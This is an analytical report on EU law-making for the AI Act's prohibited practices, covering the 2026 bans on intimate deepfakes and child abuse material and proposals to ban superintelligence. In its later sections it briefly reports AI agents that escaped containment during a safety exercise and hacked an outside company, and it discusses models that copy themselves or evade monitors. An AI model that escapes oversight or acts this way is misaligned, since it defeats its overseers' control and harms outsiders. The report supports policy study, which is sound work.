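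The Advisory Forum, made up of companies, civil society and academics, can write opinions and recommendations when the Board or the Commission requests them. The scientific panel consists of independent experts who advise the AI Office, mainly on general-purpose models. It can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. Alerts concern enforcement of the existing rules. The Commission might well conclude from an alert that those rules are inadequate, but an alert does not start the legislative process.

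### Adding a prohibition to another proposal

Even if the European Commission does not want to propose a ban, the Parliament and the Council can add one by amending a suitable law that the Commission has proposed. The 2026 prohibitions entered the Act this way. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to simplify the Act and delay its high-risk rules, and its proposal contained no new prohibitions.

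The Court of Justice requires amendments to stay within the scope of the Commission's proposal, and the Parliament's own rules exclude amendments that do not relate directly to the text. A new point in Article 5 would fit easily into a bill that already amends the AI Act, but not into an unrelated one, such as a bill on fisheries. Supporters of a new ban therefore depend on the Commission to propose changes to the Act, though any reason related to AI rules may be enough.

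This route is faster but skips some of the preparation. In a 2016 agreement on law-making, the Parliament and the Council committed to assessing the impact of their own substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary. A prohibition can therefore enter the text at this stage with hardly any published analysis. The lack of analysis is tolerable for a narrow ban on something almost everybody condemns, but it would be a serious weakness, politically and perhaps also in court, for a ban on models that millions of people use for ordinary work.

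### From the proposal to a vote

Article 294 TFEU sets out the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Parliament and the Council jointly adopt a law after up to three readings. The institutions have developed many informal practices around it.

The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment before making a proposal that is likely to have significant effects. The assessment compares the options and estimates their costs and benefits, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body within the Commission, checks its quality. For a ban linked to a model's capabilities, the Commission would have to estimate the value of the products Europeans would lose and weigh it against a harm that may not have occurred anywhere. However, the law does not strictly require an assessment. In a 2019 case about firearms rules, the Court of Justice accepted that a law can be valid without one if the legislature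 had enough other information.

National parliaments receive the Commission's proposal at the same time as the Parliament and the Council, and have eight weeks to object on grounds of subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Each national parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers, making 54 in all. If objections reach a third of the votes, normally 18, the Commission must review the proposal, but it may keep it. If they reach a majority and the Commission still keeps the proposal, the Parliament or the Council can end the procedure on that ground. Objections reached the lower threshold in 2012, 2013 and 2016, and the Commission withdrew only the 2012 proposal. A prohibition that the Parliament or the Council adds later does not start a new eight-week period, so the national parliaments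 may never formally examine it.

In the European Parliament, one or more committees handle the proposal. The internal market and civil liberties committees jointly handled the original AI Act. A member called the rapporteur drafts amendments and negotiates with the other political groups. The committee votes on the result, and the full Parliament can confirm or reject it as a mandate for negotiations.

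The Council prepares its own mandate in parallel. Officials from the member states go through the text in a working party, and their ambassadors to the EU settle most of the remaining points. Ministers may take over the hardest ones. The country holding the Council's rotating six-month presidency chairs most of this work, which gives it considerable influence over how soon the Council is ready.

Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in trilogues. The Treaty does not mention these meetings, but in practice they produce most of the final wording. Each side brings its own version, and they work through the differences until they reach a provisional agreement. A new prohibition can easily change at this stage, since a deal may depend on adding an exception or a single word such as "reasonably".

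### The votes and the three readings

If the trilogues succeed, the remaining steps are usually a formality. The Parliament adopts the agreed text as its first-reading position by a simple majority of the votes cast. When the Council approves that position, the law is adopted. The presidents of the two institutions sign it, and it appears in the EU's Official Journal. It enters into force on the date it specifies or, if it specifies none, on the twentieth day after publication. Its rules may apply only from a later date, to give companies time to prepare.

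The first reading has no time limit, so passing a law in a single reading can still be slow. The original AI Act needed only one reading, yet more than three years passed between the proposal and the Council's final vote. The Digital Omnibus took less than eight months, so the procedure can evidently move quickly when governments want it to.

If the Parliament and the Council do not reach a deal, the Council adopts its own position and a second reading begins. The Parliament then has three months to respond. If it approves the Council's text or takes no decision, that text becomes law. To reject or amend the text, the Parliament needs 361 votes, however many members are absent. If 600 members voted for or against, 301 votes would be enough to add a new prohibition at first reading but not at second reading.

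The Council then has three months to accept all of the Parliament's amendments. If it does not, a Conciliation Committee with equal numbers from each side meets and has six weeks to agree on a joint text. The Parliament and the Council then have another six weeks to adopt that text at third reading, and the proposal fails if either does not. The stages after the first reading take at most about thirteen and a half months, including all extensions.

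### Counting a majority in the Council

The Council votes on a new prohibition by qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, this requires 55% of the member states, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

The Council updates the population figures every January. Agence Europe's *Updating of EU Member States' population figures for calculating qualified majority voting* (2024) gives a total of 451,028,881 for 2025, so the governments in favour had to represent at least 293,168,773 people. Germany accounted for 18.49% of the total. Together with France, Italy, Spain and Poland, it made up about two-thirds, enough to meet the population condition. Those five states would still need ten more to reach the required 15. If the ten smallest joined them, the proposal would pass with roughly 71%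 of the population.

Opponents can block a law in two ways. If 13 states refuse to support it, only 14 are left and it fails, however few people the 13 represent. Four or more states can also block it if together they have more than 35% of the population. The table applies these rules to invented coalitions, using the 2025 figures.

| States not in favour | Approximate share of population | Result |
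|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and Italy | 47% | Passes, because a blocking minority needs four states |
| Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 47% | Fails |
| Germany, France, the Netherlands and Luxembourg | 38% | Fails |
| The 12 smallest states | 8% | Passes, with 15 in favour |
| The 13 smallest states | 10% | Fails, with 14 in favour |

Malta has about 0.1% of the EU's population, yet its vote decides the outcome in the second row. The third row shows a more realistic way for a contested ban to fail. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, notes that Germany and France need only a few partners to block a decision. If both opposed a ban on frontier models, they could block it with two more states that together have a little over 1% of the EU's population.

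### How the Commission can resist an amendment

The Commission has no vote in the Parliament or the Council, but it can make an amendment it opposes much harder to pass. Under Article 293(1) TFEU, the Council must be unanimous to amend a Commission proposal, with exceptions that include conciliation and the third reading. Usually the Commission takes part in the trilogues, accepts the compromise and alters its proposal to match, which it may do until the Council acts. The Council can then adopt the text by qualified majority.

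If the Commission does not consent to a change to its bill, the Council must be unanimous to approve that change at first reading. For example, if the Parliament added a capability-linked ban to a bill amending the AI Act and 26 governments agreed, the 27th could still stop the Council from approving the ban, however small the country. The Council must also be unanimous at second reading to accept any amendment on which the Commission has given a negative opinion.

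A determined majority could still get around the unanimity requirement. The Council could adopt a first-reading position without the ban, and the Parliament could restore the ban at second reading with 361 votes. The Council, lacking unanimity, would not accept it, and the bill would go to conciliation. There the Council's side needs only a qualified majority to agree on a joint text, and the same majority is enough in the Council at third reading. The Commission cannot prevent this by giving a negative opinion, but the process is slow and would delay the rest of the bill.

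The Commission's stronger option is to withdraw the proposal. The Treaties do not mention this power, but the Court of Justice settled its limits in 2015 in Case C-409/13, *Council v Commission*. The case arose from a general framework for emergency loans to countries outside the EU, which the Commission proposed in 2011 so that it could approve each loan without a separate law. The Parliament and the Council agreed to keep passing a law for every loan. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2013, arguing that this change would defeat the proposal's purpose, and the Council sued.

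The Commission won, but the judgment does not give it a general veto. The Commission may withdraw a proposal when an amendment would distort it so much that the proposal could no longer achieve its objectives. It must explain its reasons to the Parliament and the Council and, if they challenge those reasons, support them with convincing evidence or arguments. It must also cooperate sincerely with the other institutions, so it should object during the negotiations and give them a chance to respond. The Court linked the power to the period before the Council has acted, so the Commission probably cannot withdraw a proposal after the Council has adopted its first-reading position.

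Whether adding a ban on frontier models would justify withdrawing a bill depends on the bill's purpose. If the purpose were to make powerful models easier to sell in Europe, the Commission could plausibly argue that the ban defeated it. The argument would be much weaker for a bill that mostly postponed deadlines for high-risk systems, since the ban would not affect the postponement. By withdrawing the bill, the Commission would also lose the rest of its proposal. Supporters of a new prohibition therefore do best to attach it to a bill that the Commission badly needs.

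Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* credits France and Spain with the addition and reports that Germany and Slovakia supported it. The Council adopted its position on 13 March.

The Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees acted at almost the same time, approving a joint report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. Michael McNamara, one of the two rapporteurs, called the ban something "that our citizens expect of the co-legislators", in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. On 26 March the full Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

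Parliament and the Council had therefore each decided to add a ban before they began negotiating. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* pointed out at the time that only the Council's draft included child sexual abuse material. Both drafts limited the ban to systems without adequate safeguards.

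## How two prohibitions were added in 2026

The Parliament and the Council have changed the Article 5 list only once so far, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 did not change Article 5, but the final law, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December.

### A bill about deadlines

The Commission proposed the Omnibus mainly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the Act's rules for high-risk systems were late. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), the Commission wanted to link their start to the availability of standards, with final dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. It also proposed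 to give the AI Office a larger role in enforcement and relax some duties on companies.

If the Omnibus had not become law by 2 August, the high-risk rules would have taken effect on the original date, with the standards still missing. Few people in the negotiations wanted that. The deadline made it risky to add a new ban, because an argument over the wording could delay the whole bill. But the deadline also made the bill, and anything attached to it, unusually likely to pass.

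### The dispute over Grok

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Grok produced such images on a large scale, and many appeared in public posts. On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act.

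Sexual deepfakes were already a familiar problem, but people mostly associated them with small apps built to make them. Grok was a general-purpose product on one of the largest platforms in Europe, so a ban limited to specialised "nudification" apps would not have covered it.

The scandal very probably helped produce the amendment, though the evidence for this is mostly timing. The recitals of the Omnibus refer to the spread of nudification applications but do not mention Grok or X.

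### From a Spanish proposal to two drafts

By late February, Spain had proposed that the Council use the Omnibus to add a prohibition. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects comments from 21 governments, due by 26 February. Ireland supported a ban that would also cover child sexual abuse material, but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia backed Spain but warned against duplicating existing EU law, a concern similar to the second condition in the Commission's own review. Finland did not want to add any prohibited practices because they could complicate the talks and delay the law's adoption until closer to August.

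Belgium agreed with Spain's aim but did not want it to delay the bill. It was also waiting for the Council's lawyers to analyse the inclusion of the ban, which was sensible because amendments have to stay within the scope of the Commission's proposal. In the final law, recital 3 describes the bill's purpose as addressing "implementation challenges", and recital 11 justifies the new prohibitions partly on the ground that they clarify companies' obligations, "thereby addressing implementation challenges". The drafters seem to have chosen the phrase to bring a new ban within the scope of a bill about simplification.

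Only the last version of the Council's draft mandate included the ban. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* credits France and Spain with the addition and reports that Germany and Slovakia supported it. The Council adopted its position on 13 March.

The Parliament acted at almost the same time. Its internal market and civil liberties committees approved a joint report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, Michael McNamara, one of the two rapporteurs, called the ban something "that our citizens expect of the co-legislators". The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

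Both institutions had therefore decided to add a ban before negotiating with each other. Their drafts differed in coverage, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. Only the Council's included child sexual abuse material. Both drafts limited the ban to systems without adequate safeguards.

| Text | Intimate material without consent | Child sexual abuse material | Role of safeguards |
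|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 19 November 2025 | No ban | No ban | None |
| Council position, 13 March 2026 | Banned | Banned | Ban limited to systems without adequate safeguards |
| Parliament committees' report, 18 March 2026 | Banned, for images and videos | No separate ban | "Effective" measures exempt providers and deployers |
| Final law, 8 July 2026 | Banned, for images, videos, audio and similar material | Banned | "Reasonable and adequate" measures protect providers, unless the system is intended for such material |

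The final law fixed some weaknesses in the committees' draft, which appears in the report of the European Parliament (2026). The draft placed the ban at the end of the list, as point (ha), and exempted any provider or deployer (an organisation or person using a system) with effective safety measures. It had no separate rule for systems built to make such images, and it did not take the deployer's intent into account. It also covered only depictions of an "identifiable natural person", which would include a real child but not an invented one.

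The committees' draft included a sentence in Article 5 stating that the ban does not stop providers from developing the capabilities concerned. In the final law, this statement appears only in recital 12, where it helps to interpret the ban but creates no exemption of its own.

### The deal and the final votes

Negotiators reached an agreement about six weeks after the Parliament's March vote. It is usually dated 7 May, but the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives 6 May, perhaps because the talks ran overnight. On 13 May the member states' ambassadors confirmed the text, and the Council promised the Parliament in a letter that it would approve the same wording.

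The full Parliament voted on the deal on 16 June. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note written the next day, two groups on the right had tabled rival amendments, three from Patriots for Europe and eleven from the European Conservatives and Reformists. Members could vote on these only if they first accepted a motion from the Patriots to reopen the negotiated text. None of the amendments passed, and Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

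Support fell from 89% of those taking part in March to 65% in June, mainly because many more members abstained. Both votes were on the whole package, including the delays to the high-risk rules, so neither figure measures support for the ban alone. The June majority was still large enough to meet the 361-vote threshold for the Parliament to amend or reject a text at second reading.

On 22 June, the Council's secretariat suggested approving the law as an "A" item, the Council's term for a point that needs no debate (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply.

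### What points (ba) and (bb) prohibit

Point (ba) of Article 5(1) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. Point (bb) concerns systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, which it defines by reference to a 2011 directive on crimes against children. Point (bb) applies regardless of consent and even if the child is not identifiable. Recital 11 confirms that the concern extends to wholly synthetic material.

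Like most of the older prohibitions, both points cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. On their own, they would be extremely broad, since almost any capable image generator can produce a nude. A new paragraph 1a therefore limits them to three situations, two for providers and one for deployers. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) described the same division just after the May deal.

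First, a provider may not release a system whose intended purpose is to generate or manipulate the prohibited material, such as an app marketed for undressing anyone in a photograph. Under the Act, intended purpose depends partly on the provider's advertising and instructions, so a company that advertises an app for making nudes cannot avoid the prohibition by calling it an ordinary photo editor in its terms of service.

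A provider can also break the ban with a system meant for something else entirely, such as a general image generator or a chatbot. This requires all of the following:

1. The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the prohibited output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. A user can obtain that output without significant technical modification of the system.
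3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The word "reproducible" should protect a provider whose system produces one bad image by chance, but not one whose users share a prompt that reliably produces such images. A provider that did a reasonable job before release may still end up without adequate safeguards if it ignores reports that people have found a way round its filters.

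Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting certain uses, and letting people report abuse. The measures have to be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The recital sets no figure for "sufficiently", so regulators and courts will have to settle that case by case. It makes the duty to correct misuse depend on how the provider released the system, because a company that runs its generator through its own website can monitor misuse, while a developer whose model anyone can download has much less control.

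A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the prohibited material. The ban therefore covers someone who gets around a chatbot's strong safeguards to produce it, even though the chatbot's provider has done nothing wrong. It does not cover a designer who uses an image generator with weak safeguards to make furniture catalogues, or one who gets a prohibited image by accident.

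The ban on use does not cover people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes them. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is outside the Act, though criminal law may well apply. Most of the people who typed requests into Grok would probably have been outside it too. The ban depends on the rules for providers to prevent that kind of abuse.

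### The limits of the ban

Consent under point (ba) must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the generation or manipulation itself. Somebody who agreed to pose for a nude photograph has not thereby agreed to let an AI system turn it into a sex video. Under recital 12, a company that builds a system to make intimate images of consenting adults should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. The recital also allows for medical uses, including emergencies in which a patient cannot consent.

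The material must be realistic, meaning that it depicts the person credibly, even if the scene is implausible. The ban covers a convincing nude image of a politician on the moon, but not an obvious cartoon. Under another new paragraph, 1b, editing an existing intimate image does not count as manipulation for point (ba) if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. For example, brightening a picture or replacing its background does not count.

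Point (ba) also does not cover partial nudity if the image shows no intimate parts and no sexually explicit activity. Many of the requests to Grok were for images of people in bikinis or underwear. Point (ba) would have covered some of the resulting images, since the recital counts exposed buttocks and breasts as intimate parts, but not all of those that caused the outcry.

Point (bb) has an exception where a "without right" defence applies under national law. Recital 13 gives two examples. Police may need to generate such material in an investigation, and testers may need to try to obtain it to check whether a system complies with the ban.

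Recitals 14 to 16 explain how the prohibitions relate to other law. The legislature accepted that they interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but considered them proportionate because they are narrow and require only reasonable safeguards from providers whose systems have other purposes. Prosecutors can still bring criminal charges for the same conduct, as long as nobody is punished twice for the same offence. Victims keep their remedies under national law, such as the right to protect their own image.

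### Fines and enforcement

The Act's highest fines apply to the new points, as they do to the rest of Article 5. For many breaches, the Omnibus gave "small mid-caps" (companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized firm) the lower of the two possible maximum fines. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this does not extend to breaches of the new ban. Small and medium-sized firms do get the lower maximum for those breaches, so a nudification app company with a turnover of 2 million euros could be fined at most 7% of that, or 140,000 euros. For such a business, an order to leave the market may matter more than the fine.

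The Omnibus also changed who enforces the ban against the largest companies. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most systems where the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the underlying general-purpose model. It has the same responsibility for AI built into the very large platforms covered by the Digital Services Act. Grok appears to fit both descriptions, so the AI Office would handle a case against its provider. National authorities will still handle most cases involving small specialised apps that run on another company's model.

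### How long it took

The intervals in the table start on 26 February, when governments' comments were due. Spain must have made its proposal somewhat earlier, so the true intervals are slightly longer.

| Step in 2026 | Date | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' comments due | 26 February | 0 |
| Council position | 13 March | 15 |
| Parliament position | 26 March | 28 |
| Political deal | 7 May | 70 |
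| Final vote in the Parliament | 16 June | 110 |
| Council approval | 29 June | 123 |
| Signature | 8 July | 132 |
| Publication | 24 July | 148 |
| Entry into force | 27 July | 151 |
| Application | 2 December | 279 |

The two prohibitions went from an early proposal to a law in force in about five months, and began to apply about nine months after the proposal. The original eight took nearly four years, from the Commission's draft in April 2021 until they began to apply in February 2025, though they were part of a much larger law.

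Nine months understates how long the process can take, because Spain did not have to wait for a bill. The law entered into force 250 days after the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the prohibitions began to apply 378 days after the proposal. If a prohibition needed its own proposal, the Commission would also need time to prepare it, probably with an impact assessment.

### Did the annual review work?

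The argument that the system for updating the list worked as intended starts with recital 10. There the European Union recalls that Article 112(1) requires regular reviews of the list, and concludes that developments since 2024 make an amendment necessary. On this reading, the Commission gathered evidence and found that the list did not cover a serious new practice, and the legislature amended the list to cover it.

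This account does not fit the dates well, because the Commission adopted its first review report on 20 May, 13 days after the political deal. The text that the ambassadors confirmed on 13 May already cited Article 112(1), a week before the report was adopted. Lawyers later edited the recital, changing "as notably shown by" Article 112(1) to "as laid down in", but nobody added a reference to the report's findings. The recital mentions the duty to review the list and attributes the need for a change to technological and social developments.

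The Commission's own bill is stronger evidence against the review. Respondents repeatedly raised sexual deepfakes in the public consultation, which closed on 18 July 2025. Four months later, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act but did not include a ban on them. It may not have finished its analysis, or it may have wanted to keep new prohibitions out of a bill meant to lighten the rules. The ban came from governments and members of the Parliament after the Grok scandal.

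The review may still have helped out of public view. By March the Commission had written to a member of the Parliament that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, which weakened any argument that a new ban was unnecessary. That view would also have made it hard for the Commission to oppose the amendment. Its position mattered because without the Commission's consent the Council would have had to be unanimous at first reading, and Finland had been against adding prohibitions.

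Even so, the open Omnibus bill seems to have mattered far more than the annual review. Spain could have made the same proposal without a review, and would probably have found similar support. Without the Omnibus, the finding on deepfakes would have gone into a report that recommended further analysis, and any ban would have had to wait for the Commission to draft a law. It is harder to judge how much public pressure contributed, since the scandal and the bill arrived within weeks of each other. The suggestion to ban AI made for malware offers a rough comparison. It came up in the same review, but there was no scandal behind it and no government pushed to add it to the Omnibus. The Commission is still monitoring the issue.

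## What separates a ban on a use from a ban on a capability

The 2026 prohibitions fit neither type of ban exactly. Paragraph 1a of Article 5 lists a system's "capabilities" among the features that can bring a general image generator under the ban, but a provider may still sell a generator with those capabilities if it adds good enough safeguards. The legislature therefore has more than two options. The table sets out five triggers, starting with the one that depends most on what people want from a system.

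| Trigger | The ban applies when | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The provider or user intends the system for the forbidden end | Apps made for nudification; untargeted scraping of faces; the malware ban that one member state suggested |
| Context or effect | Somebody uses the system in a forbidden setting, or it affects people in a forbidden way | Emotion recognition at work; social scoring; manipulation that causes significant harm |
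| Missing safeguards | Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get a forbidden output, and the provider has not taken adequate steps to prevent it | General image generators under paragraph 1a |
| Release threshold | A model about to go on sale can do a specified thing to a specified degree, whatever its purpose or safeguards | None in Article 5 |
| Development threshold | A planned or existing model passes a set level of capability or size, even if nobody releases it | The 2026 bills to ban superintelligence |

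A ban that depends on a system's purpose, context or effect is a ban on a use, and the two thresholds would create bans linked to capability. A ban on systems that lack safeguards falls in between, because it depends only partly on what the system can produce.

A company can breach a single prohibition in several ways. The law firm Wiggin quotes point (a) as covering manipulation "with the objective or with the effect of distorting behaviour", so a company can breach it by either intending or causing the distortion. Point (d), on predicting crime, covers putting a system into service only if this is done "for this specific purpose", a phrase quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It also covers any use of a system to make the forbidden predictions.

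Whether a rule bans missing safeguards or sets a release threshold depends on what the testers measure. If they test the product as customers will receive it, a dangerous model with excellent filters passes, so the rule is about safeguards even if it is written in terms of capabilities. Under a release threshold, they test the underlying model with its filters removed, and a dangerous model fails regardless of what the provider adds afterwards.

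What triggers a ban is also a separate choice from which acts it forbids. Article 5 forbids releasing or using a nudification app, but not building one. New British offences cover making such a tool as well as supplying it, according to the Home Office's guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). So a ban on a narrow kind of product can cover development, and a ban linked to capability could be limited to release.

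Legislators who want to act before anyone knows what a model can do sometimes regulate by size. According to Congress Docket, the US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) would impose a moratorium on building new AI data centres. Computing operations and buildings are much easier to count than dangerous abilities, but they are a rough guide to them, because a small model trained on certain biological data could be more dangerous than a huge one trained on novels.

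Most existing rules restrict uses rather than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined provisions in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Prohibitions there concern what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so "enforcement waits on harm".

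### Hard cases

A chatbot that persuades lonely users to hand over their savings can breach point (a) because of that effect, even if its provider did not intend it, so nobody has to measure how persuasive the model is. An equally persuasive model that has not harmed anyone, and is not reasonably likely to, would not breach it. Banning a model for its persuasiveness alone would require a threshold for persuasiveness.

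A nudification app is the simplest case, since it is made for the banned use. A general image generator with weak filters shows most clearly how the triggers for the two kinds of ban differ. Suppose two companies build products on the same model, and only one filters requests for nude images of real people. Paragraph 1a bans the unfiltered product and allows the other. A release threshold for the ability to make realistic nudes would ban both, along with most good image generators.

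A model that gives substantial help towards making a mass-casualty weapon is harder to ban. A ban based on purpose would not cover it, because its provider sells it for research or programming. A ban on using it to make a weapon would apply, but a fine under the AI Act is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder. The ban therefore has to bind the provider before an attack, which means basing it on missing safeguards or on one of the thresholds.

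A model that can copy itself to other computers without authorisation fits the scale worst, because there may be no user with a forbidden purpose. The forbidden "output" would be a series of actions, such as obtaining passwords and renting servers, which a filter on text might not recognise. Adequate safeguards would include limited permissions and well-guarded model files. Self-copying could also happen before release, while the developer is still testing the model. In September 2026, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Systems still under test harmed an outsider, though not by self-copying, and a release threshold would have come too late to prevent it.

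Supporters of a ban on superintelligence make the same point about timing. The British MP Alex Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that "nobody will control it once it exists". If Sobel is right, only a development threshold would address the worry, because a developer could comply with a ban on selling a superintelligent system by keeping it in its own data centre.

### How the 2026 bills define superintelligence

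Sobel introduced a bill in the UK Parliament on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government did not support the bill and that its next debate was due on 13 November. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills of this type rarely become law.

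Under the definition in the draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a system qualifies if it can seriously damage UK security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition doesn't mention intelligence, which avoids arguments about what intelligence is. But whether a system qualifies also depends on the defenders, so better cyber defences could take a system out of the definition without any change to the system itself. "Circumvent" is also a much easier test to meet than "neutralise". Many ordinary criminals circumvent the police, so whether a system qualifies would depend mostly on the "serious damage" requirement.

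In practice, four "precursor skills" would matter more than the definition. They are abilities to act without meaningful human direction:

1. breaking into computer systems
2. manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
3. acquiring money and other financial resources
4. developing dangerous technologies, including biological and nuclear weapons

The draft makes it an offence to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, and it counts activities designed to materially improve one of these skills as facilitating that development. If the work does produce such an improvement, the draft presumes a substantial risk, but the prosecution must still show that a reasonable person would have stopped or taken more care. An individual can be imprisoned for life, and a company can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Intended benefits are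 no defence to the intentional offence. A company that trained a model to find and exploit weaknesses in its clients' networks, so that the clients could fix them, might therefore commit a serious crime long before anything resembling superintelligence existed.

Self-copying is not on the list of skills, though Sobel's article gives it as one reason to fear superintelligence. A minister could add it to the list by regulation.

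In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 23 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of artificial superintelligence. One covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The other covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place.

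The word "match" greatly lowers the threshold. In the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) described the threshold as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, which is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. Leading models already match skilled people at many kinds of mental work, so under "match or exceed" a prosecutor could argue that a banned system is already on sale. The summary also does not specify whether a system must match an average adult, an average specialist or the best specialist in each field, which are very different thresholds.

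In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), Lord Tarassenko preferred a five-level scale from a Google DeepMind paper. The scale begins with the ability of an unskilled person. A scale like that at least makes the comparison with human ability explicit. But somebody would still have to choose the tasks, and the choice matters because a model can be far better than every human at mathematics and worse than a competent secretary at organising a week of meetings.

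The other definition avoids the comparison with human skill but cannot be tested directly, because a system would have to cause a catastrophe to show that it met the definition. An earlier British proposal, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, has the same problem because it defines superintelligence by the ability to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Testers can only look for component abilities, such as hacking or evading a monitor, and infer the rest. The British draft's list of precursor skills is therefore more workable, but it also covers much more.

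### The safeguards clause as a template

Supporters of a ban on dangerous frontier models do not need to start from superintelligence, since Article 5 now contains a closer precedent. The argument for using the 2026 safeguards clause as a template has five steps:

1. The clause applies to systems whose providers intend no harm.
2. It turns on what users can reproducibly get from the system, and it names training and capabilities among the possible causes.
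3. Its consequence is a bar on release.
4. The reasons the legislature gave for it, severe risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and "abuse at scale", apply at least as strongly to help with mass-casualty weapons.
5. The legislature could therefore add a prohibition on frontier models with dangerous capabilities without inventing a new kind of ban.

The first step is clearly correct. Since 2026, Article 5 has dealt with more than bad purposes, forbidden settings and harmful effects, so the once-good objection that it is limited to these no longer holds.

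The second step is only partly right. Capability can make a forbidden output foreseeable, but a system breaches the ban only if it also lacks adequate safeguards. The third step needs the same qualification, since a provider that fixes its product can then release it.

Recital 12 is the obvious text to cite against the template, because it states that the ban should not stop providers "developing the technical capabilities" that image, video and audio generators need. Opponents can argue that the legislature considered and rejected a ban on capability. The European Parliament's committees had wanted a similar sentence in Article 5 itself, which suggests that the point mattered to them.

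The recital is a weaker objection than it first seems, however. It protects the general ability to make images, without which there would be no lawful image generators. The equivalent in biology would protect a model's ability to reason about cells and proteins, which hardly anyone proposes to ban. The recital also refers to developing capabilities, whereas the template concerns release. The legislature wrote the recital for images, so it would not bind a later legislature that wanted to treat weapons differently.

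Recital 12 shows that the legislature objected to the failure to control what an unsafe image generator can do, not to the ability itself. In Recital 14, it relies on the same distinction to defend the ban as a proportionate limit on business, because providers of general systems need only take reasonable and adequate measures. Supporters of a release threshold could not use that defence and would need a new justification.

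The fourth step is strong on the severity of the harm but weaker on evidence. Recital 11 describes a practice that was already spreading and hurting people. For weapons, the legislature would have to act on tests and forecasts. That is sensible when nobody wants to wait for the harm to occur, but it differs from the case that persuaded governments in 2026.

The clause is therefore a precedent for banning the release of a frontier model only when the model lacks adequate safeguards against a named danger, and not because of what the model could do if its safeguards were removed.

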